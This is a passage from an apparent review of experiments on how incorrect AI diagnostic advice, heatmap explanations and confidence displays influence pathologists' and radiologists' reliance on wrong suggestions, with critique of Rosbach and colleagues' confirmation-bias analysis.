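Wrong advice can do harm without changing a clinician's mind. If a pathologist makes a mistake and the model makes a similar one, the agreement may reassure her. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for this false confirmation in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a molecular test can miss a mutation if a sample contains too little tumour.

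The experts first estimated alone. At least two weeks later, they estimated again with a figure from a real cell-detection model, which was accurate on about half of the images. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

The display showed one typical tumour cell and one typical non-tumour cell, chosen by the model's confidence, but no explanation map. The experts could also switch on coloured dots that marked every cell the model had detected. The dots are closer to the model's answer than to an explanation of it, although they would let a pathologist notice, for instance, that the model had counted immune cells as tumour. Everyone had the same display, so the experiment cannot show whether the examples or the dots made false confirmation more or less likely.

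Rosbach and colleagues concentrated on cases in which the experts' final estimates were more than five percentage points off. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the model's figure:

| Distance between the two figures | Weight of own first estimate | Weight of the model's figure | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 points | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
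| More than 15 points | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

The researchers conclude that experts gave more weight to wrong advice when it resembled their own wrong estimate. The evidence is suggestive, but the weights in the first row are hard to estimate. If an expert's first figure is 40%, the model's is 45% and the expert's final figure is 44%, it is hard to tell which of the first two mattered more. The first row is also the only one that the researchers limited to cases where the expert and the model erred in the same direction. A more direct measure is how far experts moved towards the model's estimate, as a share of the gap between it and their own first estimate. This differed less, at 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the movement may be ordinary variation between two attempts.

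Confirmation bias may not explain the time-pressure result of Rosbach and colleagues. They measured how the gap between the final estimate and the advice grew with the gap between the first estimate and the advice. The slope was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, which they interpret as weaker confirmation bias under pressure. But an expert who always moves 40% of the way towards the advice would produce a slope of 0.6 without any confirmation bias. If her first estimate is 40% and the advice is 60%, she ends at 48%, and the remaining gap of 12 points is 0.6 of the original 20. A lower slope may therefore only mean that people moved further towards the advice.

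The researchers added the analysis in the table because fixed weights could produce such a slope, but they did not repeat it for the time-pressure condition. Their separate measure of reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown, a statistically significant increase. The safest conclusion is that hurried experts relied more on the model, whether or not it agreed with them.

### Why the results differ

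Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from the way the wrong advice arose, because this determines what an explanation could have revealed:

| Experiment | Origin of the wrong advice | What the explanation could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pesapane and colleagues | Researchers shifted the category | A conflict with the original prediction, if the heatmap stayed the same |
| Kayser and colleagues | The model's own mistakes | Evidence in the wrong place, but not a misreading of the right place |
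| Jabbour and colleagues | Systematically biased models | The irrelevant feature, if the viewer could interpret it |
| Rosbach and colleagues | The detector's own miscounts | Individual cells counted wrongly, with the dots switched on |

Only the first of these found a large reduction in reliance on wrong advice, and it may also be the only one in which the explanation contradicted the advice.

Overall accuracy can hide how maps affect clinicians when the model is wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with AI predictions, and finally with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, and the gain from adding maps was not statistically significant. This need not contradict the mammography result. If a model is wrong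 in 10% of cases and heatmaps reduce how often clinicians follow its wrong advice from 36% to 18%, overall accuracy rises by less than two percentage points. A small study could easily miss an improvement of that size, so researchers need to report results for wrong predictions separately.

Heatmaps can help a reader check whether a model used a particular nodule, but they help less in choosing between adjacent categories of suspicion for a mass, or in judging whether a tissue sample contains 30% or 45% tumour cells.

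AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark a cancer, and that eye tracking showed they looked at those cases less closely. The experiment tested AI prompts, not explanation maps, but a map with no colour on the cancer might have a similar effect by suggesting that the area needs no further attention.

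How readers handle wrong advice depends heavily on their experience. In an experiment summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested BI-RADS categories, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers responded to false AI marks on brain scans. Neither experiment tested the effect of adding a heatmap.

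| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with right and then wrong advice | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI and then with a false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7%, 19.8% | 63.3%, 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3%, 24.8% | 60.0%, 46.7% |
| High | 82.3%, 45.5% | 63.3%, 63.3% |

In the heatmap study, the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong advice that came before their own decision, and the two most experienced followed 30.0%. With heatmaps, these rates fell to 20.0% and about 17%, respectively. Differences between pairs of readers are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the larger experiments. Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital clinicians, many of whom presumably read X-rays less often than radiologists do. This may be one reason the odd heatmaps did not make them suspicious. In pathology, too, experience does not guarantee that clinicians will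 resist wrong advice. Most of Rosbach and colleagues' experts had practised for at least ten years.

The effect of a map's quality depends on the reader's experience, because an expert may reject a map that a novice would accept. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, the heatmaps mainly highlighted the zone between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists concentrated on the lesion. The radiologists found the heatmaps unintuitive at first. Heatmaps alone did not improve their accuracy, but heatmaps shown with the model's certainty level raised it by 2.8% (p = 0.045). The certainty level was the strongest influence on whether they changed a diagnosis. This agrees with the three-site X-ray study, in which confidence was a modest but more dependable guide to errors than the map. But showing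 the certainty level helps only if it is well founded, because a model that is confident but wrong could mislead readers further.

Reaching a judgement before seeing the AI result, as *The Pathologist* recommends, may by itself do little to protect clinicians from wrong advice. Without heatmaps, the radiologists studied by Pesapane and colleagues followed wrong AI advice almost as often when they saw it after making a first decision as when they saw it before.
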